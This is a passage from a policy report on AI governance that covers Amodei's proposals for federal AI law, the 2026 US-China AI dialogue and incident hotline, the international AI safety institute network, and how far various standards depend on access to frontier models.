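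Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm caused by its negligence. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the first three elements would achieve much unless somebody had the power to reject a bad risk report. He thinks a company could satisfy such a requirement without becoming safer if it wanted to.

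Amodei has an interest in a law that resembles what Anthropic already does, since complying would cost his company less than its competitors. He says that Anthropic also spreads its practices through recruitment. It asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he claims, without giving figures, that these companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, a company could keep some influence during a pause as long as good researchers wanted to work there.

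### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about testing and incidents, but not on any common standard. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and decided to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the decision. In September, Trump and Xi met in Washington and added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the next round of talks was due in November.

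On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their new AI dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of them (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi were to continue the talks in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

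The incident channel could produce the first rule that both countries share, because they would have to decide what counts as a serious incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Negotiators would have texts to start from, since California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and SC 42 is working on a standard for what an incident report should contain.

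Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that the talks will go much further. He told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. On this view, a pause that narrowed the gap could make cooperation harder. But the two countries agreed to share testing practices while they were still racing, so neither had to give up its ambitions to begin cooperating.

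The international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024. Its ten members included the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China. They have run joint tests of models to compare their methods. In late 2025 the network changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation. It writes no binding rules, but a test that several governments already use would be an obvious candidate for a formal standard.

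### Which rules needed the newest models

Europe passed the first broad law on frontier models, although the United States leads in AI capability. The law's content still owes a good deal to American companies, because its code of practice built on their safety frameworks. Capability seems to have mattered more for developing the first version of a safety practice, while making it compulsory seems to have depended more on political will and a large market.

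Access to the newest models also matters more for some texts than for others. The following classification is a judgement based on each text's subject.

| Text or activity | Did it depend on the newest models? |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 | No. They concern how an organisation manages AI. |
| Chinese standards for large models | Probably not. Chinese models were behind the frontier at the time. |
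| EU code and SB 53 | Not to write, but companies have to test new models to apply them. |
| White House Accord | Not to write, but auditors would need access to models. |
| Government tests by CAISI and AISI | Yes, when they assess the current frontier. |
| Amodei's speed limits | Partly. The case for them draws on what companies observe in their own research. |

Work on the first four kinds of text could continue through a long pause. Testing would become harder if the most advanced models came from another country. CAISI depends on American companies' cooperation to examine closed models before release, and a Chinese developer that took the lead would have little reason to cooperate. CAISI could still download Chinese open-weight models, as it did with GLM-5.2, but only after their public release.

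The EU would be in a somewhat better position because its powers apply to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. The AI Office could ask DeepSeek for the same information it asks of OpenAI. But a Chinese company could refuse and give up its European customers, and the EU would then have no direct way to inspect the model.
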